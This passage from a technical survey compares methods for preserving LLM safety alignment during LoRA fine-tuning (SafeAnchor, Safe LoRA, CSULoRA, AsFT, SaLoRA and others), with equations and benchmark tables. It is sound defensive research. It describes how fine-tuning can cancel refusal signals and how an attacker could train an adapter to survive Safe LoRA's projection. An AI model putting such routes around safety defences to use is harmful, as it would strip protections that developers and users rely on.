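Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks without erasing what it learned from the earlier ones. Its methods apply to fine-tuning if one treats safety as the first task and the user's data as the second. But the developer has already done the safety training and usually publishes neither the data nor a separate safety adapter, so anyone who wants to protect the first task must reconstruct it from the weights or from new safety examples.

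### One adapter per task

In O-LoRA, the 2023 method mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues train a new adapter for each task and freeze all the earlier ones, which stay active. Freezing alone does not prevent forgetting, because all the adapters add their outputs to the same layer, and a new one can cancel what an old one contributes. They therefore penalise overlap between the new adapter and each earlier one. In the notation $\Delta W = BA$, the loss for task $t$ is

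$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i<t} \|B_i^\top B_t\|_F^2$$

Each entry of $B_i^\top B_t$ is the dot product of an old column and a new column. The penalty is zero when every new column is orthogonal to every column of the earlier adapters. Older methods kept new updates orthogonal to stored gradients from past tasks, but storing those gradients takes too much memory in a large model. Wang and colleagues assume that a trained adapter's columns span roughly the same directions as those gradients.

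T5-large, a text model from Google, was trained on text classification tasks one after another. Average accuracy at the end was 75.8% using separate adapters with the penalty, 66.4% using separate adapters without it, and 43.7% using a single adapter throughout. Training on all the tasks at once gave 80.0%.

Another experiment with O-LoRA is closer to the safety problem because it measured abilities that the new tasks did not train. After training on Alpaca, LLaMA-7B scored 37.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Training on the classification tasks then lowered the score to 28.6% with separate adapters and to 33.6% with O-LoRA.

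### Overlap in A or in B

Papers disagree about which factor O-LoRA constrains, probably because the original paper swaps the letters $A$ and $B$. The choice of factor changes what the method protects. *CoDe-LoRA* (Liu, Fang and He, 2026) and *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) put the penalty on $A$ instead of $B$ and require $A_iA_t^\top = 0$.

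Suppose an old safety adapter copies the first coordinate of its input to the first coordinate of its output, so that $A_s = (1, 0)$ and $B_s = (1, 0)^\top$. On a harmful prompt with activations $(3, 4)$, it outputs $(3, 0)$, and later layers treat the 3 as a signal to refuse.

- **Constraint on $B$:** the new adapter can write only to the second output coordinate. The refusal signal stays at 3 whatever the new adapter reads, but the second coordinate can change on any prompt.
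- **Constraint on $A$:** the new adapter can read only the second input coordinate. It adds nothing on a prompt with activations $(3, 0)$. On $(3, 4)$, however, it can read the 4, multiply it by −0.75 and cancel the refusal signal completely.

Constraining $B$ thus gives an output-side guarantee like SaLoRA's, and constraining $A$ gives an input-side one like GuardSpace's. Either constraint also makes the two updates orthogonal as whole matrices, since

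$$\langle B_sA_s, BA\rangle_F = \operatorname{tr}(A_s^\top B_s^\top BA) = \operatorname{tr}(B_s^\top B\,AA_s^\top)$$

is zero when either $B_s^\top B$ or $AA_s^\top$ is zero.

### The alignment difference as task zero

The alignment difference $V$ could stand in for the missing safety adapter. One would truncate its singular value decomposition to the $k$ main directions and split the result into two factors:

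$$V \approx U_k\Sigma_kQ_k^\top = B_sA_s, \qquad B_s = U_k\sqrt{\Sigma_k}, \qquad A_s = \sqrt{\Sigma_k}\,Q_k^\top$$

The aligned weights already contain $V$, so there is no adapter to add, and LoRA freezes those weights anyway. Fine-tuning would then proceed as in O-LoRA, with the penalty

$$\lambda\|B_s^\top B\|_F^2 = \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\|u_i^\top B\|^2$$

which resists movement most in the directions where alignment training changed the weights most.

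Dividing $B$ by 10 and multiplying $A$ by 10 makes the penalty 100 times smaller without changing the update $BA$. Penalising $\|U_k^\top BA\|_F^2$ instead would fix this. A hard constraint would replace $B$ with $(I - U_kU_k^\top)B$, which is SaLoRA's construction with directions taken from $V$.

No published experiment appears to have tested this design, though two come close. Yang and colleagues used a reversed penalty to discourage movement along $V$ during training. The harmful score stayed high, but the penalty may have been too weak. Ponkshe and colleagues remove the part of each update that lies along the main directions of $V$, but only after training.

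This penalty may do little to preserve safety. O-LoRA protects an earlier adapter that is low-rank, but $V$ is often close to full rank, so truncating it leaves part of the alignment training unprotected. The penalty also protects chat formatting and tone as well as safety. And if a fine-tuning update overlaps with the main directions of $V$ no more than with random ones, as Ponkshe and colleagues found, the penalty has almost nothing to remove.

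A developer could make safety a better first task by training refusals as a separate adapter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the main directions of such an adapter with those of the original weights and found similarities typically below 0.1, while full fine-tuning for safety gave values generally above 0.4. This suggests that a safety adapter can be fairly separate from the model's main directions, but not that safety has a special subspace, since low similarity is normal in high dimensions. However, in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), forcing further separation by projecting a safety adapter off the top 64 input and output directions of the existing weights lowered safety scores, and the remaining update had to be scaled up to compensate.

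### SafeAnchor

SafeAnchor (Guo, Wu and Yiu, April 2026) reconstructs the safety task from examples. It is designed for models fine-tuned several times in a row, for instance on medicine, then law, then code.

The procedure starts with 500 examples from BeaverTails, a mixture of harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. For each adapted matrix, Guo, Wu and Yiu compute the Fisher information matrix $F$ described earlier and keep the leading eigenvectors that account for 90% of its total, about eight on average. If $\Pi$ is the projector onto those eigenvectors, the task gradient $g$ becomes

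$$\hat g = (I - \Pi)g + \alpha\,\Pi g, \qquad \alpha = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 0.5\operatorname{tr}F\right)$$

The relaxation coefficient $\alpha$ restores part of the task gradient's protected component where safety seems less important. It depends on the trace of $F$, which is the average squared length of the safety gradients. If the trace is 2 or more, $\alpha$ is zero and the projection is strict. If the trace is 0.5, the task gradient keeps 75% of its protected component.

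Two other parts of the method, a KL term and a replay step, do not rely on projection. The KL term, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, penalises changes in the model's answers on the safety examples. Its gradient bypasses the projector so that a step that restores safety can use the safety directions. After each domain, Llama Guard checks the model's answers to 200 harmful prompts from the HarmBench test set. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below its original value, the procedure trains the model for 200 steps on a mixture of safety and domain data. This replay was needed only three times in 15 rounds of fine-tuning. Finally, the procedure recomputes the protected directions and merges the new ones with the old.

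### What the projection adds

Guo, Wu and Yiu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. The model's safety score started at 91.4 and fell to 78.3, 61.5 and 43.6 after each domain with plain sequential LoRA, compared with 89.8, 87.1 and 85.2 with SafeAnchor. Average performance on the three domains was 62.7 for LoRA and 61.4 for SafeAnchor. Results for Mistral-7B-Instruct were similar, with final safety scores of 39.2 for LoRA and 82.6 for SafeAnchor.

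The ablation adds the components one at a time, with each figure averaged over five runs.

| Configuration | Safety score | Domain score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Safety directions identified, no projection | 44.2 | 62.5 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Relaxed projection and KL term | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| All components, including replay | 85.2 | 61.4 |
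| All components, directions never updated | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Strict projection provides about 35 of the 42 points that separate SafeAnchor from plain LoRA, but it lowers domain scores by about four points. The KL term and replay together add only about three points, which makes this comparison the paper's clearest evidence that the projection matters.

Relaxing the projection raised both the safety score and the domain score. The safety gain is odd, because allowing task updates in protected directions should have made safety slightly worse. One explanation is that the relaxed layers matter little for refusals, and learning more of the task there means the layers that do matter have to change less.

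The size of the effect is also surprising, since the projector removes only about eight directions from a 131,072-dimensional space. Removing eight random directions would hardly change the gradient, so the gradients from medical, legal and coding data must have had large components in these particular ones. These directions might be specific to safety, or training on any question-and-answer data might use them heavily. Guo, Wu and Yiu report that a random subset of training data has no such dominant directions, which favours the safety-specific explanation. A more direct control would project out the eight leading directions from ordinary instruction data and test whether this preserved safety equally well.

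Refusals make up only a third of the safety score, which averages the refusal rate on HarmBench, the score on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 100 minus a measure of social bias. Plain LoRA's drop of 47.8 points is a loss of 143.4 points across the three parts. Refusals can account for at most 100 of these, so the truthfulness and bias parts must have fallen by at least 43.4 points combined. That is a lot for a model whose MMLU score fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. Two separate tests give more direct evidence about refusals. After all three domains, SafeAnchor refused 78.4% of harmful requests that carried an optimised jailbreak suffix, compared with 31.2% for plain LoRA. On the WildGuard jailbreak test, SafeAnchor scored 81.3 and plain LoRA scored 38.7.

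### A projected gradient is not a constrained update

The case for projecting gradients rests on a first-order approximation. If a small step $\Delta$ changes the adapter's parameters $\delta$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\delta + \Delta) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\delta) + \langle \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}, \Delta\rangle$$

so a step orthogonal to the safety gradient leaves the safety loss almost unchanged. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the same argument for the reverse problem of protecting general abilities during safety training.

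With plain gradient descent, the total update is a sum of projected gradients, so it stays in the complement of the protected subspace. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (2025) uses this fact to prove that an input-side projection leaves a layer's outputs on old tasks unchanged. SafeAnchor's pseudocode also describes a plain gradient step, but its experiments used AdamW. As the SaLoRA example showed, Adam-type optimizers divide each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size, which can turn the step back toward a protected direction. Momentum alone does not cause this problem, as *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) points out, because an average of projected gradients stays in the complement as long as the projector is fixed.

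*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reported the problem in reinforcement learning, where gradient projection with Adam led to catastrophic forgetting. Projecting the optimizer's output instead solved it. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, measured the leak in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They protected the top 99% of each weight matrix's singular directions, on both the input and output sides, and trained for 60 Adam steps on eight examples.

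| What they projected | Weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
| The optimizer's step | 0% | 0.13 |
| Both | 0% | 3.28 |

Projecting only the gradient prevented most of the damage, even though most of the change still fell in the protected subspace. Projecting the step as well removed this leak entirely but resulted in more damage. The share of the change that leaks therefore does not reliably indicate the harm. That share may also be much smaller in SafeAnchor, which protects a tiny part of the space instead of nearly all of it, but Guo, Wu and Yiu do not report it.

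SafeAnchor's relaxation coefficient creates a further problem because Adam tends to undo a partial projection, as Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*. Suppose the projector keeps 25% of the gradient along a protected direction. Adam divides the step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which also falls to 25% along that direction, so the step becomes four times larger and returns to its original length. This is exact only when the protected direction is a single parameter, but in a 256-million-parameter model the predicted increase came within 8% of the measured one at eight projection strengths.

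Their repair is to compute the running size from the original gradient and use the projected gradient only for the direction of the step. Over eight text domains, this lowered their measure of forgetting to 9.1, from 11.0 with ordinary projection and 12.6 with no protection. On a harder sequence, whose domains overlapped more, ordinary projection methods scored between 12.5 and 12.8, barely better than 13.2 with no protection. The repair scored 14.1 on this sequence when the projection strength was fixed, which was worse than no protection, and reached 9.4 only when the strength fell automatically as the overlap grew. A safety defence that works on an easy fine-tuning task could fail in the same way on a task whose gradients overlap heavily with the safety directions.

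### Restricting the factors does not restrict their product

Even a perfect projection of the optimizer's step would control only the entries of $B$ and $A$, while the model's behavior depends on their product. When both factors change, the update changes by

$$(B + \delta B)(A + \delta A) - BA = \delta B\,A + B\,\delta A + \delta B\,\delta A$$

A first-order analysis omits the last term, and the first two depend on the current values of $A$ and $B$, so a direction that was safe at the start of training may not stay safe.

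The standard initialization, which sets $B$ to zero, makes this worse. The gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$, where $G$ is the gradient with respect to the full weight matrix, so it is zero until $B$ changes. A Fisher matrix computed on a fresh adapter is therefore zero for every entry of $A$, and the protected directions involve only $B$. SafeAnchor computes its first subspace before any fine-tuning, so with this initialization its projector would leave $A$ unconstrained throughout the first domain.

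Suppose safety depends on a single weight, in row 1 and column 2, and a rank-1 adapter starts with $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = 0$. Changing $B$ alone affects only column 1, and changing $A$ alone has no effect while $B$ is zero. The safety gradient is therefore zero for both factors, so the method protects nothing. Training can then move $A$ to $(1, 1)$ and $B$ to $(1, 0)^\top$, which adds 1 to the safety weight even though every step satisfies the constraint.

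Recomputing the directions after each domain helps, since the result drops from 85.2 to 80.1 without it, but the correction comes only after that domain's training ends. The old directions also keep their meaning only while $A$ stays similar, because the effect of a change to $B$ on the weights depends on $A$. SafeAnchor's pseudocode starts a new adapter for each domain, but Guo, Wu and Yiu found an average cosine of 0.82 between the protected directions at the start and after the third domain, which would be unlikely with an unrelated random $A$ each time. They may have reused the adapter or its starting values.

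None of this applies to a constraint on output directions, which holds for any $A$. One can enforce it under any optimizer by replacing $B$ with $(I - UU^\top)B$ after each step, or by building the projector into the adapter as SaLoRA does. SafeAnchor's constraint can't be enforced this way because its eigenvectors are patterns across all the entries of $B$ and $A$ together.

### Penalties on weights and on activations

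*AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) uses Fisher information in a penalty instead of a projection. The penalty on the alignment-sensitive part of the update, $P_A\Delta W$, is $\lambda_A\|F^{1/2}P_A\Delta W\|_F^2$, which penalises changes most heavily where $F$ is largest. A milder penalty applies to the rest of the update, and a "collision" penalty discourages the two parts from changing the same entries.

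They compute $F$ from the loss on the new task, which would normally find directions that matter to that task. They call these directions alignment-critical because, in a separate check, even small movements along them made a model refuse fewer harmful prompts. But disturbing the directions that a task depends on most could damage many abilities, including refusal.

In their main result, Das and colleagues reduced "alignment drift" by up to 50% compared with standard fine-tuning of a Llama 3 model, with little loss of task performance. They measured drift by refusals and toxicity on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. Their main component ablation reports task accuracy rather than refusals, so it does not show which of the penalties preserves safety.

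Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, penalise changes in activations, which avoids the problem with products of factors. They work on guard models, classifiers that screen requests before they reach another model. From 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, they find 32 directions per layer that capture the difference between the two groups and the variation within each. These form the columns of $U$. During fine-tuning they add the penalty

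$$\lambda_t\,\big\|f \odot U^\top\big(h(x) - h_0(x)\big)\big\|^2$$

where $h_0(x)$ and $h(x)$ are a layer's activations on a safety prompt before and during fine-tuning, and $f$ gives each direction a weight. The strength $\lambda_t$ rises when the task gradient and the safety gradient conflict. The penalty includes the combined effect of all the earlier adapters, which SaLoRA's layer-by-layer guarantee misses, but it acts only on the chosen prompts. Hossain and colleagues call $f$ Fisher information, although their formula uses the average squared activation along each direction. It therefore gives priority to directions with large activations, whether or not the model's decisions are sensitive to them.

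They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples with rank-8 adapters. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 75% with the penalty. These rates come from a phrase search on 20 prompts, so a single prompt changes the rate by five percentage points. The search also suits guard models poorly, since it could not classify 90% of LlamaGuard's answers even before fine-tuning. A larger test of WildGuard, judged by LlamaGuard-3-8B, is more informative. The attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the penalty.

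### What strict orthogonality costs

Keeping tasks apart prevents interference, but it also stops a new task from building on what an old one learned. Liu and colleagues quantify this with the share of an unconstrained update that lies in the input directions of earlier adapters,

$$\rho = \frac{\|\Delta W P\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}$$

where $P$ projects onto those directions. Strict orthogonality discards exactly this share. They trained T5-large on a sequence of classification tasks with O-LoRA, with and without its penalty. The penalty cut $\rho$ from about 5% to about 0.5%. Removing it raised the model's average score on each next task, before any training on that task, from 43.70 to 49.45. The discarded 5% was evidently useful, though the comparison covers a single task order and random seed.

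Liu and colleagues avoid the trade-off by keeping a separate adapter for each task and choosing one for each request. That would not work for safety, because the model must refuse harmful requests whichever adapter is active.

Orthogonality can also make little difference, good or bad. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, with a new rank-16 adapter for each, and then asked questions that required applying the earlier facts. Accuracy was 46.7% with O-LoRA's penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit. The penalty did reduce the average overlap between adapters, from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale where 1 means identical subspaces. But two random 16-dimensional subspaces of the model's 2,560-dimensional activation space would overlap by about 0.006, so the adapters were already nearly orthogonal without it. The training data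 mattered far more. On a slightly broader set of questions, accuracy on earlier facts fell from 46% to 1% when each fact was taught with one repeated statement instead of varied examples.

Forgetting can therefore happen without much overlap between adapters. In the repeated-statement runs, when the model answered wrongly about a forgotten fact, it mostly gave the newest fact instead. The old fact still kept much of the probability it had gained in training. Refusals may fail in a similar way, since a few safety examples can bring them back. If so, keeping a new adapter orthogonal to a safety adapter would not reliably prevent the loss of refusals.

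Chavan and colleagues' main experiments are the best evidence that a very strict constraint can still leave room to learn, though they did not measure refusals. Their method changes full weight matrices, not adapters, and protects the top 99% of singular directions on both sides. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, this leaves 41 directions free on each side, or 1,681 free coefficients, far fewer than the 65,536 parameters of a rank-8 adapter. Qwen3-8B still learned new domains about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning and kept much more of its earlier ability. Matching ordinary fine-tuning, however, required recomputing the protected directions every ten steps, which reduced earlier ability by another three to five points.

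Replay takes the opposite approach to overlap, because training on old examples lets the optimizer find changes that serve both tasks. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) compares six continual-learning methods, none of which uses orthogonal adapters, as ways to preserve safety during fine-tuning. The tests covered three models and both harmless and poisoned data. DER, which keeps a memory of earlier examples, achieved the best balance of safety and usefulness.

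## Constraining during training compared with projecting once afterwards

The constraints in the last three sections apply during training, so they require control of the training run. Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) instead projects the adapter once, after training, and later papers often use it as a baseline. Training-time constraints are harder to apply, so they are worth using only if they give a better balance of safety and task performance.

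### How Safe LoRA chooses what to project

Safe LoRA treats each adapted weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get $V$, and build $C$ from it, usually with the fast substitute described earlier.
2. Fine-tune the adapter with ordinary LoRA.
3. Compute the cosine between the trained update and its projection:

$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W, C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\|\Delta W\|_F\,\|C\Delta W\|_F}$$

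4. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$. Otherwise leave $\Delta W$ as it is.

The user can instead choose a number $K$ and project the $K$ matrices with the lowest cosines. Hsu and colleagues don't project every matrix by default because the update also contains what the adapter learned about the task.

If $C$ is an exact projector, $\langle \Delta W, C\Delta W\rangle_F$ equals $\|C\Delta W\|_F^2$, so $s$ is $\|C\Delta W\|_F/\|\Delta W\|_F$. A threshold of 0.35 selects the matrices that would keep less than about 12% of their squared norm after projection. The rule therefore projects the updates that projection would nearly remove and leaves unchanged those it would alter least.

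With the substitute, the scale of $V$ affects the size of the projected update, as shown earlier, but not $s$. The threshold therefore can't detect when projection would almost erase a matrix's update.

### What Safe LoRA achieved in its own tests

Each cell in the table gives the score before fine-tuning, after plain LoRA and after Safe LoRA. GPT-4 graded harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a search for refusal phrases determined attack success. Utility is the MT-Bench score out of 10 or, for the summary task, the percentage word overlap.

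| Model and training data | Harmfulness | Attack success (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | 1.06 / 4.66 / 1.06 | 3.0 / 95.8 / 3.0 | 6.31 / 4.54 / 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 harmful examples | 1.10 / 4.64 / 1.10 | 7.3 / 94.9 / 6.4 | 5.18 / 5.85 / 5.05 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 1.06 / 2.25 / 1.09 | 3.0 / 86.7 / 6.7 | 6.31 / 5.06 / 5.62 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries and 100 harmful examples | 1.06 / 2.63 / 1.30 | 3.0 / 45.5 / 8.8 | 34.0 / 50.7 / 49.8 |
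| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, summaries and 100 harmful examples | 1.10 / 1.65 / 1.27 | 6.4 / 20.6 / 10.3 | 28.7 / 49.4 / 49.0 |
| Gemma, summaries and 100 harmful examples | 1.03 / 3.80 / 2.21 | 2.1 / 93.3 / 32.4 | 32.4 / 50.0 / 46.5 |

For the purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues projected every adapted matrix, and Llama-2's scores, as noted earlier, are about what deleting the adapter would give. Llama-3's scores are consistent with this too, because harmful training had raised its MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85 and projection also removed that gain. Projection had a similar effect after full fine-tuning of Llama-2 on the same data, lowering harmfulness from 4.71 to 1.05 and returning MT-Bench to 6.40.

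The summary task is a better test, because erasing the whole adapter would have returned the overlap score to 34%. Hsu and colleagues projected only seven of Llama-2's 64 adapted matrices, which kept the score near 50% and cut attack success from 45.5% to 8.8%. For Llama-3 they projected about 35% of the matrices. These results show that a few matrices can account for much of the harm, but not that $V$ identifies the safe part of those matrices. Deleting the seven adapters outright might have worked just as well, and Hsu and colleagues did not report that control.

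Safe LoRA also kept harmfulness low as the share of harmful data rose, but only when more matrices were projected. Hsu and colleagues projected 7 matrices with 10% harmful data, 18 with 30% and 34 with 50%. Harmfulness stayed between 1.2 and 1.3, while plain LoRA scored 3.5 with 30% harmful data and 3.9 with 50%. Safe LoRA's overlap score stayed near 50%. Someone who doesn't know the harmful share would have to choose how many matrices to project by testing the model's safety.

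Hsu and colleagues suggest that purely harmful training can be detected from the distance between each update and its projection. On their similarity scale, the Llama-2 adapter scored 0.80 after training on Alpaca, 0.73 after the mixed data and 0.45 after purely harmful data. But if the substitute shrinks most directions almost to zero, this distance is close to the size of the update, and a large harmless update could look as suspicious as a harmful one.

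### Shrinking the update instead of cutting it

CSULoRA, which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues posted in May 2026, also edits a finished adapter but has no threshold. As described earlier, it divides the update into four blocks, keeps the one inside the main input and output directions of $V$, and shrinks the others. The shrinkage factors come from a minimum-change problem. If $\Delta W_0$ is the trained update and $\Pi_b$ extracts block $b$, the corrected update minimises

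$$\tfrac12\|\Delta W - \Delta W_0\|_F^2 + \tfrac12\sum_b \lambda_b\,\|\Pi_b(\Delta W)\|_F^2$$

where the sum covers the three blocks that are not fully inside. The blocks are orthogonal, so each has its own solution, $1/(1+\lambda_b)$ times its original value, which is the factor $\gamma_b$ given earlier. Doubling the whole update leaves the factors unchanged. The corrected matrix can have up to twice the adapter's rank, so Marchenko Breneur and colleagues keep only its $r$ largest singular directions to return an adapter of the original size.

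The comparison uses two small models fine-tuned on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 harmful ones. Utility is the average score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a length limit. Attack success on AdvBench is again measured by checking answers for refusal phrases. The table includes two more post-hoc methods: SPLoRA, which deletes the adapters from selected layers, and RESTA, which adds a "safety vector" to the weights.

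| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: attack success / utility (%) | Gemma-3-4B-it: attack success / utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7 / 73.6 | 2.5 / 76.5 |
| LoRA | 60.6 / 83.0 | 48.9 / 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 / 80.9 | 4.0 / 85.1 |
| SPLoRA | 52.3 / 81.2 | 50.2 / 86.8 |
| RESTA | 5.2 / 66.5 | 6.5 / 63.6 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 / 81.6 | 54.6 / 85.0 |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 71.5 / 81.8 | 49.2 / 84.4 |
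| CSULoRA | 1.7 / 79.2 | 1.4 / 85.8 |

CSULoRA returned both models to their original level of safety or slightly better. The Llama model kept about 60% of its utility gain and the Gemma model kept all of it, so the method did not erase the adapter. This is better evidence for the post-hoc approach than Safe LoRA's results on purely harmful data. However, none of the baselines scales the whole adapter down, so the experiment doesn't show whether the directions of $V$ matter or a smaller update would have been enough.

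Safe LoRA worked very well on Gemma and not at all on Llama. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, the default in the released code, for both models. At 0.35, the value Hsu and colleagues used for summaries, the rule selected very few matrices and changed almost nothing. The failure on Llama may therefore be due to the threshold rather than projection itself.

### Why the timing can matter

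A quadratic loss with two coordinates shows what an optimizer can gain from knowing about a constraint in advance. Let the adapter start at $(0, 0)$, and let the task loss be

$$L(x) = \tfrac12 (x - x^*)^\top H (x - x^*), \qquad x^* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its off-diagonal entries of 0.8 mean that the two coordinates can partly substitute for each other. The loss starts at 1.8, and free training reduces it to zero at $(1, 1)$.

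Suppose a safety rule forbids any movement in the first coordinate. Projecting after free training gives $(0, 1)$, where the loss is 0.5. Training under the rule instead minimises

$$L(0, x_2) = \tfrac12\left(1 - 1.6\,(x_2 - 1) + (x_2 - 1)^2\right)$$

which is smallest at $x_2 = 1.8$, where the loss is 0.18. The optimizer moves further in the second coordinate to make up for what it can't do in the first. Both results obey the rule exactly, but training under it secures 90% of the possible improvement, and projecting afterwards secures 72%.

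The benefit depends on the off-diagonal entry, as the losses below show.

| Off-diagonal entry of $H$ | Before training | Projected afterwards | Trained under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

If the entry is zero, the coordinates don't interact, so constraining during training and projecting afterwards give the same result. Projecting afterwards leaves the model worse at the task than it was before training if the entry is −0.8. The best solution that obeys the rule can never be worse than the starting point, because the starting point also obeys the rule.

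In a real model, the two coordinates could belong to different layers. A later layer's adapter learns from features that an earlier adapter has changed. If projection then removes the earlier change, the later adapter no longer receives the features it was trained on. This would explain why Yang and colleagues object to projecting layers separately. CSULoRA has the same limitation because its minimum-change problem uses distance from the trained weights rather than task loss. The two measures agree only if $H$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, in which case there is nothing to compensate for. A few more training steps under the rule would repair a projected adapter, but they would require the training data and the training loop again.

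The optimizer can compensate for the constraint just as well when the objective is harmful. If the data train the model to comply with harmful requests, the same calculation applies, and the constrained optimizer learns more of the harmful behavior than projecting afterwards would leave. A training-time constraint should therefore preserve more of the task, but it protects against poisoned data only if updates in the allowed directions can't produce the harmful behavior. SaLoRA blocks only 32 output directions per matrix, so the optimizer can still use many others.

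Post-hoc projection avoids this problem only if the person training the adapter doesn't account for the projection. Safe LoRA builds $C$ from two published checkpoints, so an attacker can compute the same matrix and train an adapter that remains harmful after projection. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt to the method in this way.

### AsFT against Safe LoRA

AsFT and Safe LoRA both use $V$ and neither needs safety data, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of timing. The table gives their results, as percentages, from Yang and colleagues' default experiment with Llama-2-7B-Chat on AG News.

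| Poison ratio $p$ | Harmful score, Safe LoRA | Harmful score, AsFT | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Accuracy, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 82.9 | 83.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 78.6 | 84.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 81.2 | 84.3 |
| 0.15 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 82.2 | 84.5 |
| 0.2 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Average | 6.76 | 4.08 | 80.98 | 83.78 |

AsFT's lower average harmful score comes entirely from the last ratio, $p = 0.2$. Without it, the averages are 3.60% for AsFT and 3.45% for Safe LoRA, a difference of less than one answer in 250. AsFT's accuracy advantage is more consistent. It is still 2.8 points without the last ratio, and AsFT is ahead at every ratio, as we would expect from the quadratic example.

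Safe LoRA's threshold may explain its jump to 20.0%. On clean data, its harmful score (2.4%) and accuracy (82.9%) are identical to those of plain fine-tuning, which suggests that no matrix fell below the threshold and the method changed nothing. A threshold that selects no matrices on clean data may select too few on heavily poisoned data. Hsu and colleagues avoided this by projecting more matrices as the share of harmful data grew.

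Safety also declined less with AsFT than with Safe LoRA as the dataset grew. With $p$ fixed at 0.1, Safe LoRA's harmful score rose from 2.8% with 500 examples to 8.8% with 2,500, while AsFT's was 4.0% at both sizes. Averaged over five sizes, AsFT's accuracy was three percentage points higher. The difference in safety was small across four sources of harmful examples, with average harmful scores of 6.7% for AsFT and 7.6% for Safe LoRA.

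The results for other tasks and models, all at $p = 0.1$, favour AsFT more clearly. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the task score.

| Model and task | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SST-2 | 11.2 / 89.2 | 6.0 / 93.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 36.0 / 23.6 | 14.4 / 26.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AlpacaEval | 5.2 / 54.7 | 3.2 / 58.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AG News | 26.4 / 87.8 | 15.2 / 92.3 |
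| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, AG News | 8.4 / 85.5 | 5.2 / 87.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It, AG News | 8.4 / 84.7 | 6.0 / 86.6 |

The difference in harm is largest on GSM8K. Plain fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 56.0% there, so Safe LoRA removed only about a third of the damage. Yang and colleagues report two conflicting sets of figures for AsFT on this task. AsFT is much safer than Safe LoRA in both sets, but in the one not shown here it is barely more accurate.

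Both methods left substantial harm on Llama-3, although plain fine-tuning reached 73.6%. Hsu and colleagues found that this model needs projection in about three times as many matrices as Llama-2, so a threshold chosen for Llama-2 would disadvantage Safe LoRA.

These experiments suggest that constraining updates during training preserves more task performance than projecting once afterwards. They are weaker evidence that it makes the model safer, because AsFT was run at a strength that suited it, while Safe LoRA may not have been. They also do not show whether $V$ matters, since a plain size penalty would let the optimizer compensate in the same way.

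### SaLoRA against Safe LoRA

Li and colleagues included Safe LoRA in their Alpaca experiments. Each cell gives the harmful rate in per cent at rank 16, then at rank 32.

| Model | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.7 / 31.7 | 15.7 / 14.5 | 3.5 / 4.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 15.7 / 13.8 | 10.1 / 9.4 | 2.9 / 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7 / 8.7 | 8.5 / 6.7 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
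| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82.5 / 71.7 | 63.0 / 66.7 | 31.7 / 36.5 |

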